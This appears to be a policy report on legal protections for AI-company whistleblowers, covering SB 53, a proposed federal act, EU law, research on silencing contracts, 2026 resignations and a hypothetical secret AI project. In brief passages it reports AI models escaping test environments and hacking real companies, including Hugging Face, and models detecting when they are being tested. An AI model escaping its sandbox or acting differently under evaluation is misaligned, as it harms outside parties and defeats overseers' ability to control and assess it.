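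California's *SB 53* also requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the person who reported must receive monthly updates, and that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. These summaries make it harder for a board to claim later that nobody told it. The law also removes some of the cost that silenced people at Theranos, because employees can recover their lawyers' fees if they win a lawsuit.

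### The proposed federal law

Grassley's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover far more people, including current and former employees and contractors of any employer, regardless of their job or the size of the company's models. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to act.

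They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal a leading AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief that one of these had occurred would be enough.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. An AI employee with a contract like Sarah Wynn-Williams's would therefore be in a much better position than she is, since she is trying to escape arbitration through a law on sexual harassment.

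The bill would still not fully cover OpenAI's original threat. It forbids punishing someone for providing information, including through the terms of "post-employment", which could cover a clawback from a former employee who had written to a senator. But Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity for refusing to sign a document, so he would have had to show that OpenAI was really punishing him for an earlier report. The bill also has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17, which in effect makes it an offence to put a misleading clause in a contract, so employees who don't know their rights might go on obeying such a clause.

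*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists sponsors from both parties, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. But the Senate bill had not moved by June 2026, more than a year after it went to committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its defence bill to the floor, where senators could have voted on the amendment. In September the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. Supporters would then have to persuade the negotiators to add the protections. The standalone bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before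 its term ends in early January 2027.

### European protection

The European Union has had a general whistleblower law since 2019, which member states apply through their own legislation. The AI Act extends that law to cover breaches of the Act, with full effect from August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the largest models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

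This law protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help someone report. They may report through the company's own channel or to a public authority. They can also go to the press if an authority they reported to has not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They don't have to wait if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an authority is likely to retaliate or do nothing.

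It overrides contracts more strongly than the other laws described here. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a promise of secrecy. The protection also covers trade secret claims, which the American immunity blocks only for reports to officials or lawyers. Employees cannot waive the protection, even by agreeing in advance to arbitration. A company that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another justified reason.

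A researcher in Paris could therefore rely on these protections against a non-disparagement agreement. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer that fired them under an American contract.

### Dangers that no law forbids

Most of these laws protect people who report that somebody has broken a rule, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking one. The Right to Warn signatories made this complaint in 2024, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gave an example in August 2026. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who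 foresaw this and warned the government.

They note that federal protection for private-sector staff depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York is an exception, since it also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The main laws treat such a danger differently:

| Law | Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Can the person go to the press? |
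|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | No |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Only as part of a dispute over working conditions | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it meets the catastrophic threshold | No |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| EU whistleblower law | Generally no | Yes, under conditions |

The table overstates the gap where lawmakers have made safety a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the Act, and an employee can report it on that basis. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test can be a violation even if no other law requires the test. Sayidali and her co-authors describe California's protection as applying only above the catastrophic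 threshold, but it also covers reports of these violations.

Luskin wants the federal bill to do something similar by covering breaches of a company's internal safety rules. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Her proposal would be easy for employees to use, because they could point to a written rule instead of predicting a disaster. But it would also reward companies for promising little, since an employee cannot report the breach of a rule the company never made. The bill's test of substantial and specific danger does not depend on what the company promised.

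Congress has long used that test to protect federal employees, including Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, who told The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were endangering the public. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and ruled in 2010 that her safety warnings qualified, without requiring her to show that a catastrophe was coming. An AI researcher worried about a model already in testing could probably meet the same standard, but someone worried about what a company might build in five years would have more trouble showing that the harm could happen soon.

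### How drafters try to protect real secrets

Companies have a serious objection to these laws, because a report can itself reveal dangerous or valuable information. An employee warning that a model can help make a biological weapon may need to describe the help it gave, and a report about weak security may contain details a thief could use. If the law protects people who are honestly mistaken, some of them will disclose such information for no good reason. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, written for employers, also warns that companies could face complaints about "subjective concerns", such as whether a safeguard is good enough.

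Drafters have tried to protect confidential information mainly by limiting who may receive it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a disclosure to a newspaper. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so a rival or a journalist cannot obtain them by asking the state. The European law allows public disclosure in some cases, but it excludes classified information and protects the release of secrets only when it is reasonable to think the release is necessary.

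The federal bill does less to protect sensitive technical details. It covers only "lawful" acts, so the criminal law on classified information still applies. But it lets a person report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress and, unlike the trade-secret immunity, does not require the report to be confidential. Few of those members' offices are equipped to handle instructions for stealing an AI model. Congress could reduce the danger by naming a few officials who can receive technical details securely, while leaving people free to tell any member that a problem exists.

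The bill also leaves trade-secret law unchanged. An engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous experiment would be protected from dismissal but might still face a trade-secret claim, because the existing immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The engineer could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but would have to persuade a court.

The worry about subjective complaints is weaker. The bill protects employees from punishment for reporting only if their belief was reasonable, and it leaves the company free to disagree with them or release the model anyway.

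### Proving why someone lost their job

A right to report gives employees little protection if a company can fire them and state some other reason. Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer who was due to give a safety presentation, sued the company in a California court in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok.

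He says he lost his job in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older law. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. A complaint about bias is fairly easy to connect with discrimination law, but a general warning that a chatbot is unsafe may not be easy to connect with any law, so part of what he told his managers could fall outside the statute however dangerous the problem was.

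He would then have to connect the warnings with the dismissal. California's test helps employees, because he would need to show only that the warnings were a contributing factor. xAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. SB 53 uses the same test, and the federal bill adopts a similar one from aviation law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a dismissed UBS analyst, that an employee under this kind of test does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

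Even so, the company holds most of the evidence, including performance reviews, managers' messages and records of how it treated other staff. A dismissal just before a safety presentation looks suspicious, but if an employee raises concerns often, any dismissal will fall close to one of them. Kim can demand documents once the case is under way. Before that, an employee deciding whether to sue has mostly dates and a few messages to go on, and copying more material before leaving could bring a trade-secret claim.

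Sayidali and her co-authors describe a similar dispute at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and her colleagues may conclude that objecting is dangerous either way.

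SB 53 allows employees to report anonymously, which makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. If a manager guesses who sent a report and finds another reason to dismiss that employee, the employee must first show that the manager knew who sent it.

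## Evidence on whether silencing contracts work

Lawmakers who void silencing contracts assume that the contracts keep people quiet. Economists have tested this assumption on ordinary workers, whom they can study in large numbers. There is less evidence about employees of AI companies, and most of it comes from people who spoke out anyway.

### Employer reviews after three states changed the law

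In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied what happened next on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The paper treated non-disparagement clauses as part of a broad NDA because companies often combine the two.

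Sockin and colleagues combined three comparisons of ratings: before and after each law, between states with and without one, and between industries where NDAs are more and less common. A before-and-after comparison alone would have been misleading, because the same states adopted other measures against harassment at about the same time, and these may have improved workplaces. In data on 33,000 workers, NDAs covered 41 percent of those in construction and 70 percent of those in professional and technical services. If the laws freed people to complain, ratings should have fallen most in the industries where NDAs were most common.

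Across about 3.65 million reviews, ratings fell by an additional 0.027 stars for every ten percentage points of NDA coverage. This implies a drop of about 0.11 stars in construction and 0.19 in professional services. At average coverage, the drop was 0.16 stars, or nearly 5 percent of the typical rating. One-star reviews became 16 percent more common.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) published a later version as *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. Its results are similar, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026):

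| Outcome, at average NDA coverage | 2022 draft | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Down about 5% | Down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 22% | Up 24% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up 8% | Up about 8% |
| Length of the "pros" section | No increase | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 3% | Up 6% |

Reviewers became about 20 percent less likely to hide details such as their job title, even though people who write negative reviews usually hide more. This suggests that the reviewers were less afraid of being identified, but the lower ratings could also mean that workplaces had got worse.

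The laws also banned retaliation, so the narrower contracts may not account for the whole effect. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and the 2022 draft attributes 20 to 30 percent of the effect on ratings and concealment to that coverage. The researchers knew how common NDAs were in each industry but not which reviewers had signed one. The 5 percent figure also assumes, without direct observation, that the laws would have had no effect in an industry without NDAs.

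The true effect on speech may be larger, because anonymity already gave reviewers some protection from their employers. That protection is imperfect, since more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers.

The laws seem to have affected reports to regulators too. The 2022 draft found signs of more complaints to the federal agencies that handle job discrimination and workplace safety. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which limits on NDAs led to substantially more safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

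California's STAND Act restricts secrecy in settlements over sexual assault and harassment. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), at Stanford, reports that the dramatic harms critics had forecast did not follow. It also reports that, by some accounts, settlement amounts did not fall, although employers might be expected to pay less if they cannot buy silence. Survivors who had promised silence described isolation, difficulty finding work and fear of enforcement.

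### Clauses that courts would not enforce

Courts might have refused to enforce many of the promises described in this report. Research on noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a rival, offers evidence on whether enforceability matters to the people who sign. Employers in states that generally refuse to enforce noncompetes, including California, use them about as often as employers elsewhere.

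*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to join a competitor when they did, both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that do not.

*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier paper from the same survey, gives more detail on why. It found that the clause was a factor in turning down about 40 percent of job offers from competitors. Workers' beliefs about enforcement predicted whether they saw their noncompete as a barrier, but the strength of state law did not. Workers who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it.

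Beliefs mattered much less once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the worker of the clause. Workers who had been reminded were 39 points more likely to refuse. Employers may send reminders mainly to people they expect to leave for a rival, so this does not prove that reminders work. About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision to stay or move.

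In states that do not enforce noncompetes, about 70 percent of employees believe these clauses are enforceable, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, concluded that this mistake probably causes people to pass up better jobs. Telling workers that a clause was unenforceable did not remove its effect.

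The best evidence that the clause itself changes behaviour comes from *Clause and Effect*, in which Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr randomly varied the noncompetes in about 14,000 job offers that two finance firms made to freelance recruiters. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 percent. Many workers seemed unaware of the noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job ended. Every contract kept an NDA, and the researchers found no sign that removing the noncompete led to leaks of secrets.

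OpenAI's resignation letter, which threatened people's equity units, was a similar reminder. The research also suggests that Google's assurance may not fully free DeepMind's staff from their lifetime promise. One of them suspected the promise was meant to intimidate.

### Applying this to AI researchers

A worker who breaks a noncompete usually gets a better job, while someone who criticises a former employer often gains nothing. A contract clause should therefore deter criticism more easily than it deters a job move. AI researchers may also have far more to lose than the typical survey respondent, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

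They can also afford a lawyer and find another job more easily than most workers, and some have already sold their shares. But it is harder for them to stay anonymous, because a detailed warning about a model test might point to a team of ten, while a Glassdoor reviewer may be one of thousands of employees.

The state laws freed people to discuss unlawful conduct at work, but many AI researchers worry about dangers that break no law. California's law, which took effect in January 2019, covered promises that employers required in exchange for a job, raise or bonus. OpenAI was still asking departing staff in San Francisco to sign its exit papers in 2024.

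The studies give good reason to expect that silencing contracts, even ones a court would reject, affect AI staff. They do not establish the size of the effect, because a 5 percent fall in star ratings cannot be converted into a number of missing safety warnings.

### Thirty whistleblowers

In March 2026, Beri and Baker published *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes per case gathering evidence from interviews, news reports and academic work.

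At least 26 of the 30 people had a moral motive, and at least ten had a grudge. Money was a motive in eight cases. That count may understate how much rewards can encourage reporting, since only four people used an official procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report.

Even so, a reward is remote compared with equity that a company can freeze immediately. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, although a well-documented tip is more likely than most to earn an award.

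The researchers also recorded what had made these people hesitate:

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fears about speaking out were often justified. Employers or others retaliated in 17 to 20 of the cases, and speaking out damaged 13 to 17 careers. The study has no separate category for losing pay or equity already earned, so it cannot show how much a clawback deters people.

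The table includes only people who spoke, so although legal fears look fairly unimportant in it, it can't show how many people those fears kept silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insiders discover wrongdoing and half of them fear a lawsuit. If 5 of the fearful and 25 of the others speak, 5 of the 30 whistleblowers will have feared a lawsuit, the same proportion as in the study's confirmed cases, even though the fearful were only a fifth as likely to speak. The proportion would also be 5 in 30 if legal fear were rare and deterred nobody.

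Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never reported anything. They looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but what they found was too sparse and imprecise to release. The sample also favours famous cases, which may be why only four people in it sought anonymity. Every case had some success, so people whose reports went nowhere are missing too.

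### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of its signatory list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, has 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 are for employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The large number of AI company employees who spoke publicly in 2026 might seem to show that silencing contracts no longer deter anyone.

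The signatories asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary. They did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or disclose any test results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the wording as careful and slightly vague.

Employees could sign the letter without defying management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sofia Liguori could sign under her own name while still at Google DeepMind because the letter did not criticise Google.

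Even with this support from leadership, 267 people, nearly a quarter of those who signed, did so anonymously. Some may have feared online abuse or a future employer rather than their current one.

Staff had taken a larger risk earlier in the year, when nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a dispute that was already public by then, so the signatories could take a side without using confidential information.

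### The autumn resignations

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of what he said, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

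Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Leaving that early was a real sacrifice, but it also meant that Anthropic had no vested equity it could threaten to take back. His case is weak evidence of what someone with several years of vested shares would do.

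Coxon's criticism of OpenAI is more revealing because he still owned OpenAI equity. He could have lost that equity for the same criticism under the company's exit papers of early 2024. He may have trusted OpenAI's later promise not to cancel vested units, or been willing to risk losing them.

David Robinson probably had more OpenAI equity at stake. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On OpenAI's usual four-year schedule, most of his first grant would have vested. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, calling for much stronger safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

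According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the company's culture was broken. Those remarks would plainly have been dangerous under the old non-disparagement clause. Former staff with equity can now make them, which is good evidence that OpenAI's reversal had a practical effect, although people have disputed whether the company released everyone.

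### Opinions and confidential facts

Most of what these people made public was judgement. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what competition would lead to. He also said that AI models now detect when people are testing them, a general point that did not depend on a particular unpublished result.

Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic employees who backed him, came closer to revealing inside information. Hubinger, who leads part of the company's safety research, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one, but he disclosed no document or experiment. He also estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at above 10 percent.

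The other employee, Samuel Marks, mentioned AI models that had broken out of secure test environments and hacked real companies. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so both men could discuss it without revealing a secret.

One would expect this pattern if non-disparagement promises had lost much of their force while confidentiality agreements had kept theirs, but there are other possible explanations. A person calling for a policy change may not need confidential details, and a safety researcher may withhold them because they could help someone misuse a model. Some of these people may have known nothing important beyond what their companies had already disclosed.

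## How close private silence comes to state classification

Most of the AI staff who spoke out in 2026 shared opinions but not confidential facts, much as former intelligence officers do. If a company drops its non-disparagement clause but keeps its confidentiality agreement, its staff are therefore roughly as free to talk as those officers, though the penalties are very different.

### Contracts and secrecy law side by side

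| | OpenAI's exit papers, early 2024 | Meta's severance agreement | The CIA's secrecy contract | Espionage Act, section 793 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Criticism, company secrets and its own terms | Critical or detrimental comments | Secrets, plus unreviewed writing about intelligence | National defence information |
| Whom it binds | Signers | The signer | Signers | Anyone |
| Main penalty | Loss of equity, unlimited damages | $50,000 a breach, plus an order to stop | Loss of earnings from the work, plus an injunction | Up to 10 years in prison |
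| Who must act first | The employee, if OpenAI bars them from share sales | Meta, in arbitration | The government, in a civil court | Prosecutors, in a criminal court |
| How long it lasts | No end date | Nine years so far | Life | As long as the information stays protected |
| Is the rule public? | No | Only through litigation | Yes | Yes |
| Can a subpoena override it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for unclassified facts | The government can resist |
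| Can money buy freedom? | Yes, before signing | No, while the order stands | No, the injunction remains | No |

OpenAI could penalize a critic the fastest, because it needed no one's approval to bar them from share sales. The government's nearest equivalent is its power to revoke a security clearance.

Contracts restrict more than secrecy law does when they forbid criticism or any mention of the contract itself. People listening to a former CIA officer know about the secrecy agreement and can allow for what the officer may be leaving out. Before May 2024, people listening to a former OpenAI employee did not know that a contract might forbid the employee to criticize the company.

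Unlike the state, a company cannot imprison anyone, and it usually cannot stop or punish the people who publish what an insider tells them. Meta could not stop Macmillan from selling *Careless People*. Section 793 of the Espionage Act applies to publishers as well as sources, and in 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate it. However, the government has never convicted a conventional newspaper under the Act, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the press from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

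A valid subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, overrides a private promise of silence. A judge may close the courtroom to protect a trade secret, but the witness still has to answer. If the facts are classified, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953. A judge who accepts the claim excludes the evidence, even if that ends the case. Congress can question witnesses behind closed doors, so a few lawmakers may learn facts that the public doesn't. But a subpoena is useful only when someone outside the company already suspects a problem and knows whom to question.

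Publicity also works better against contracts than against state classification. OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity within a week of Piper's first report. Congress restricted one of the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed, but he still faces criminal charges. A company can hold out too if it is willing to accept bad press, as Meta has.

Someone with enough money can sometimes accept the financial penalty and speak anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up about $1.7 million to be free to speak, and a very rich executive could in principle pay $50,000 for each statement. Meta's emergency order removed that option for Sarah Wynn-Williams, because she would be defying the arbitrator by speaking even if she paid.

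### What speaking would cost three people

An insider's expected loss from speaking is *p* × *S* + *L* + *H*: the chance of a penalty times its size, plus legal costs and career harm. Three invented people show how much depends on *p*. The assumptions are:

- **A researcher** has $2 million in vested equity and would lose all of it. Expected legal costs and career harm are $100,000 each.
- **A former executive** makes 20 critical statements at $50,000 each, and an arbitrator who found a breach would award the full $1 million. Expected legal costs are $300,000, because arbitration is expensive, and career harm is $100,000.
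- **A clearance holder** would be sentenced to 63 months, as the contractor who gave material to The Intercept was, and would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. That makes *S* $5.25 million. Expected legal costs are $100,000 and career harm is $300,000.

Treating legal costs and career harm as fixed, whatever the chance of a penalty, is a simplification, but people do bear both without being punished. The Intercept (2021) noted that a leak investigation can disrupt a federal employee's career and run up large legal bills even if prosecutors never bring charges.

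| Expected loss if the chance of a penalty is | 3% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $0.26m | $0.40m | $0.80m | $2.00m |
| Former executive | $0.43m | $0.50m | $0.70m | $1.30m |
| Clearance holder | $0.56m | $0.93m | $1.98m | $5.13m |

If all three face the same chance of a penalty, the clearance holder always has the largest expected loss. Below a 20 percent chance, the executive's expected loss is larger than the researcher's because of legal costs. Above 20 percent, the researcher's is larger because of the equity at risk. Someone who valued speaking at $1 million would speak as the executive if the chance were under 60 percent, as the researcher if it were under 40 percent, and as the clearance holder if it were under about 11 percent.

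In practice, the chances of punishment are unlikely to be equal. From 2009 to 2016, the Justice Department received an average of 39 reports a year of leaked classified information, and the Obama administration brought at least eight prosecutions, according to The Washington Times (2017). That is roughly one prosecution for every 39 reports, or just under 3 percent. The rate is rough because a prosecution may concern an older leak or several reports, and agencies do not report every leak. It also mostly describes sources who tried to stay hidden. The Intercept (2021) noted that few investigations identify a suspect, so a clearance holder who spoke under their own name would be much more likely to be prosecuted.

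A clearance holder with a 3 percent chance of prison has an expected loss of about $560,000. The researcher would face the same expected loss if the company had an 18 percent chance of cancelling the equity. If the researcher thought cancellation was 90 percent likely, the expected loss would slightly exceed that of a clearance holder with a 30 percent chance of prison. A company that controls the equity can therefore deter people about as well as the state does, provided they believe it will cancel the equity.

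Agencies sent the Justice Department 120 leak reports in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The risk of prosecution may have risen since then. In January 2026 a grand jury indicted a Maryland man on five counts of passing on defence information and one of keeping it, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. In October the FBI arrested a contractor with a top-secret clearance and accused him of giving intelligence reports to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). These cases aren't enough to calculate a new prosecution rate, because nobody has published a comparable count of recent leaks.

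The length of a prison sentence matters as much as the chance of getting one. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, was sentenced to six months in December 2026 for sending classified information to relatives, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). If a year in prison is valued at $1 million, that sentence would reduce *S* to $500,000. The researcher would then have more to lose than the clearance holder whenever both faced a chance of punishment above about 13 percent.

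The executive's loss depends mostly on how an arbitrator counts statements. For a single statement, *S* is only $50,000, and nearly all the expected loss comes from legal costs and career harm. At 105 statements, *S* reaches $5.25 million, the same as for the clearance holder. An author on a long book tour could easily make that many. An arbitrator might refuse to award that much, and bankruptcy limits what someone without the money can lose, but relying on either would offer little comfort.

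### A secret project at an AI company

Suppose a large Californian AI company has promised in its published safety framework not to let AI systems run its research without human review. It secretly has thousands of AI agents design and train its next model, with nobody checking their experiments. A safety researcher finds out. California's SB 53 covers her because her job includes assessing catastrophic risks. She has signed non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements.

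| Whom she tells | Under contract alone | If the project is classified |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Protected, if directors count as having authority over her | Only directors with clearance and a need to know |
| A lawyer | Allowed, in confidence | Only a lawyer the government has approved |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Normally forbidden |
| A federal agency | Protected | An inspector general, through secure channels |
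| Congress | Probably safe if confidential | Allowed through secure channels |
| A journalist | Breach of contract, possible lawsuit | Possibly a crime |

Her contract should not stop her from discussing the company's business with its own directors. But they may have approved the project, or may tell the chief executive that she complained. She could use the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, but the company only has to brief directors on such reports once a quarter, and thousands of agents could do a lot of research in three months.

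A lawyer could tell her whether the company has broken the law, and the trade-secret immunity covers that conversation because she suspects a violation. The company made its promise in its published safety framework, so breaking it violates SB 53 whether or not the project is dangerous. If the promise had appeared only in an executive's blog post, she might have to show a catastrophic risk instead.

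California's attorney general is the best official for her to report to, because SB 53 protects the report and the office can act on it. The office's main remedy is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which may not be enough to make a leading AI company stop. SB 53 also protects reports to a federal authority. If the company had told investors it was keeping its promise, she could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission and might receive an award.

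It is less clear whether a senator counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. The trade-secret immunity covers a confidential report to any federal official, which probably includes members of Congress, but it would not protect the employee's job. Congress has an advantage over the agencies because a committee can subpoena her and question her in public, and the company could not use her contract to stop her from answering. If the committee chose to hold a hearing, she would have a lawful way to make the facts public.

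Going to a journalist would be faster and much riskier. The company could seek an injunction and damages, and might exclude her from share sales. She would be at risk even if she left out every technical detail, because the project's existence is confidential and saying that the company broke its word is disparaging. But the company could not easily stop the newspaper, and suing her over a secret would confirm that the project was real.

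Now suppose the project is classified. The company could not classify it alone, but the Pentagon might fund the research, and officials could plausibly treat it as a scientific matter relating to national security. She could formally object that officials were hiding a broken promise to spare the company embarrassment, which the executive order forbids, but she would have to keep the secret while she waited for an answer.

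She could then tell only directors who had clearance and a need to know. Companies with classified contracts can formally exclude their other directors from such information, so the people who approved the public promise might never learn that the company had broken it. She would also need the government's permission before giving classified details to her lawyer. The trade-secret immunity would not be a defence to an Espionage Act charge. She normally could not take those details to California's attorney general either, because that office has no general right to receive federal secrets.

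She would gain one protection. A federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general or a member of Congress. She would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule. But she would have to send classified details through secure channels, and the Pentagon's inspector general would be investigating a project that the Pentagon had ordered. If an intelligence agency had commissioned the work, she would have to use the separate "urgent concern" procedure.

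Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, though their staff do. If the project were classified, members could question an employee in a closed session and cut the project's funding, but still be unable to tell the public why. The employee could face up to ten years in prison for going to a journalist. Under a contract alone, she could tell the public at the risk of her savings, but classification would leave her no lawful way to tell them herself.

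### AI staff bound by both systems

AI companies already do classified military work, so some of their staff have to obey both sets of rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to exchange briefings with the military, some classified, and to forecast risks from future AI models.

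Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An official told Vincent (2026) that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026 (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the label later that month (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

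The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight other companies that accepted its terms: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover two classes of network, one of which, Impact Level 6, stores and processes information classified up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

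Most employees of a company that supplies a model to the government never see anything classified, so supplying it does not bind them to secrecy law. But in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised that engineers with clearances would help the government use its models and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved. The contract papers show that OpenAI's engineers can work alongside military units, including the combatant commands that run American operations.

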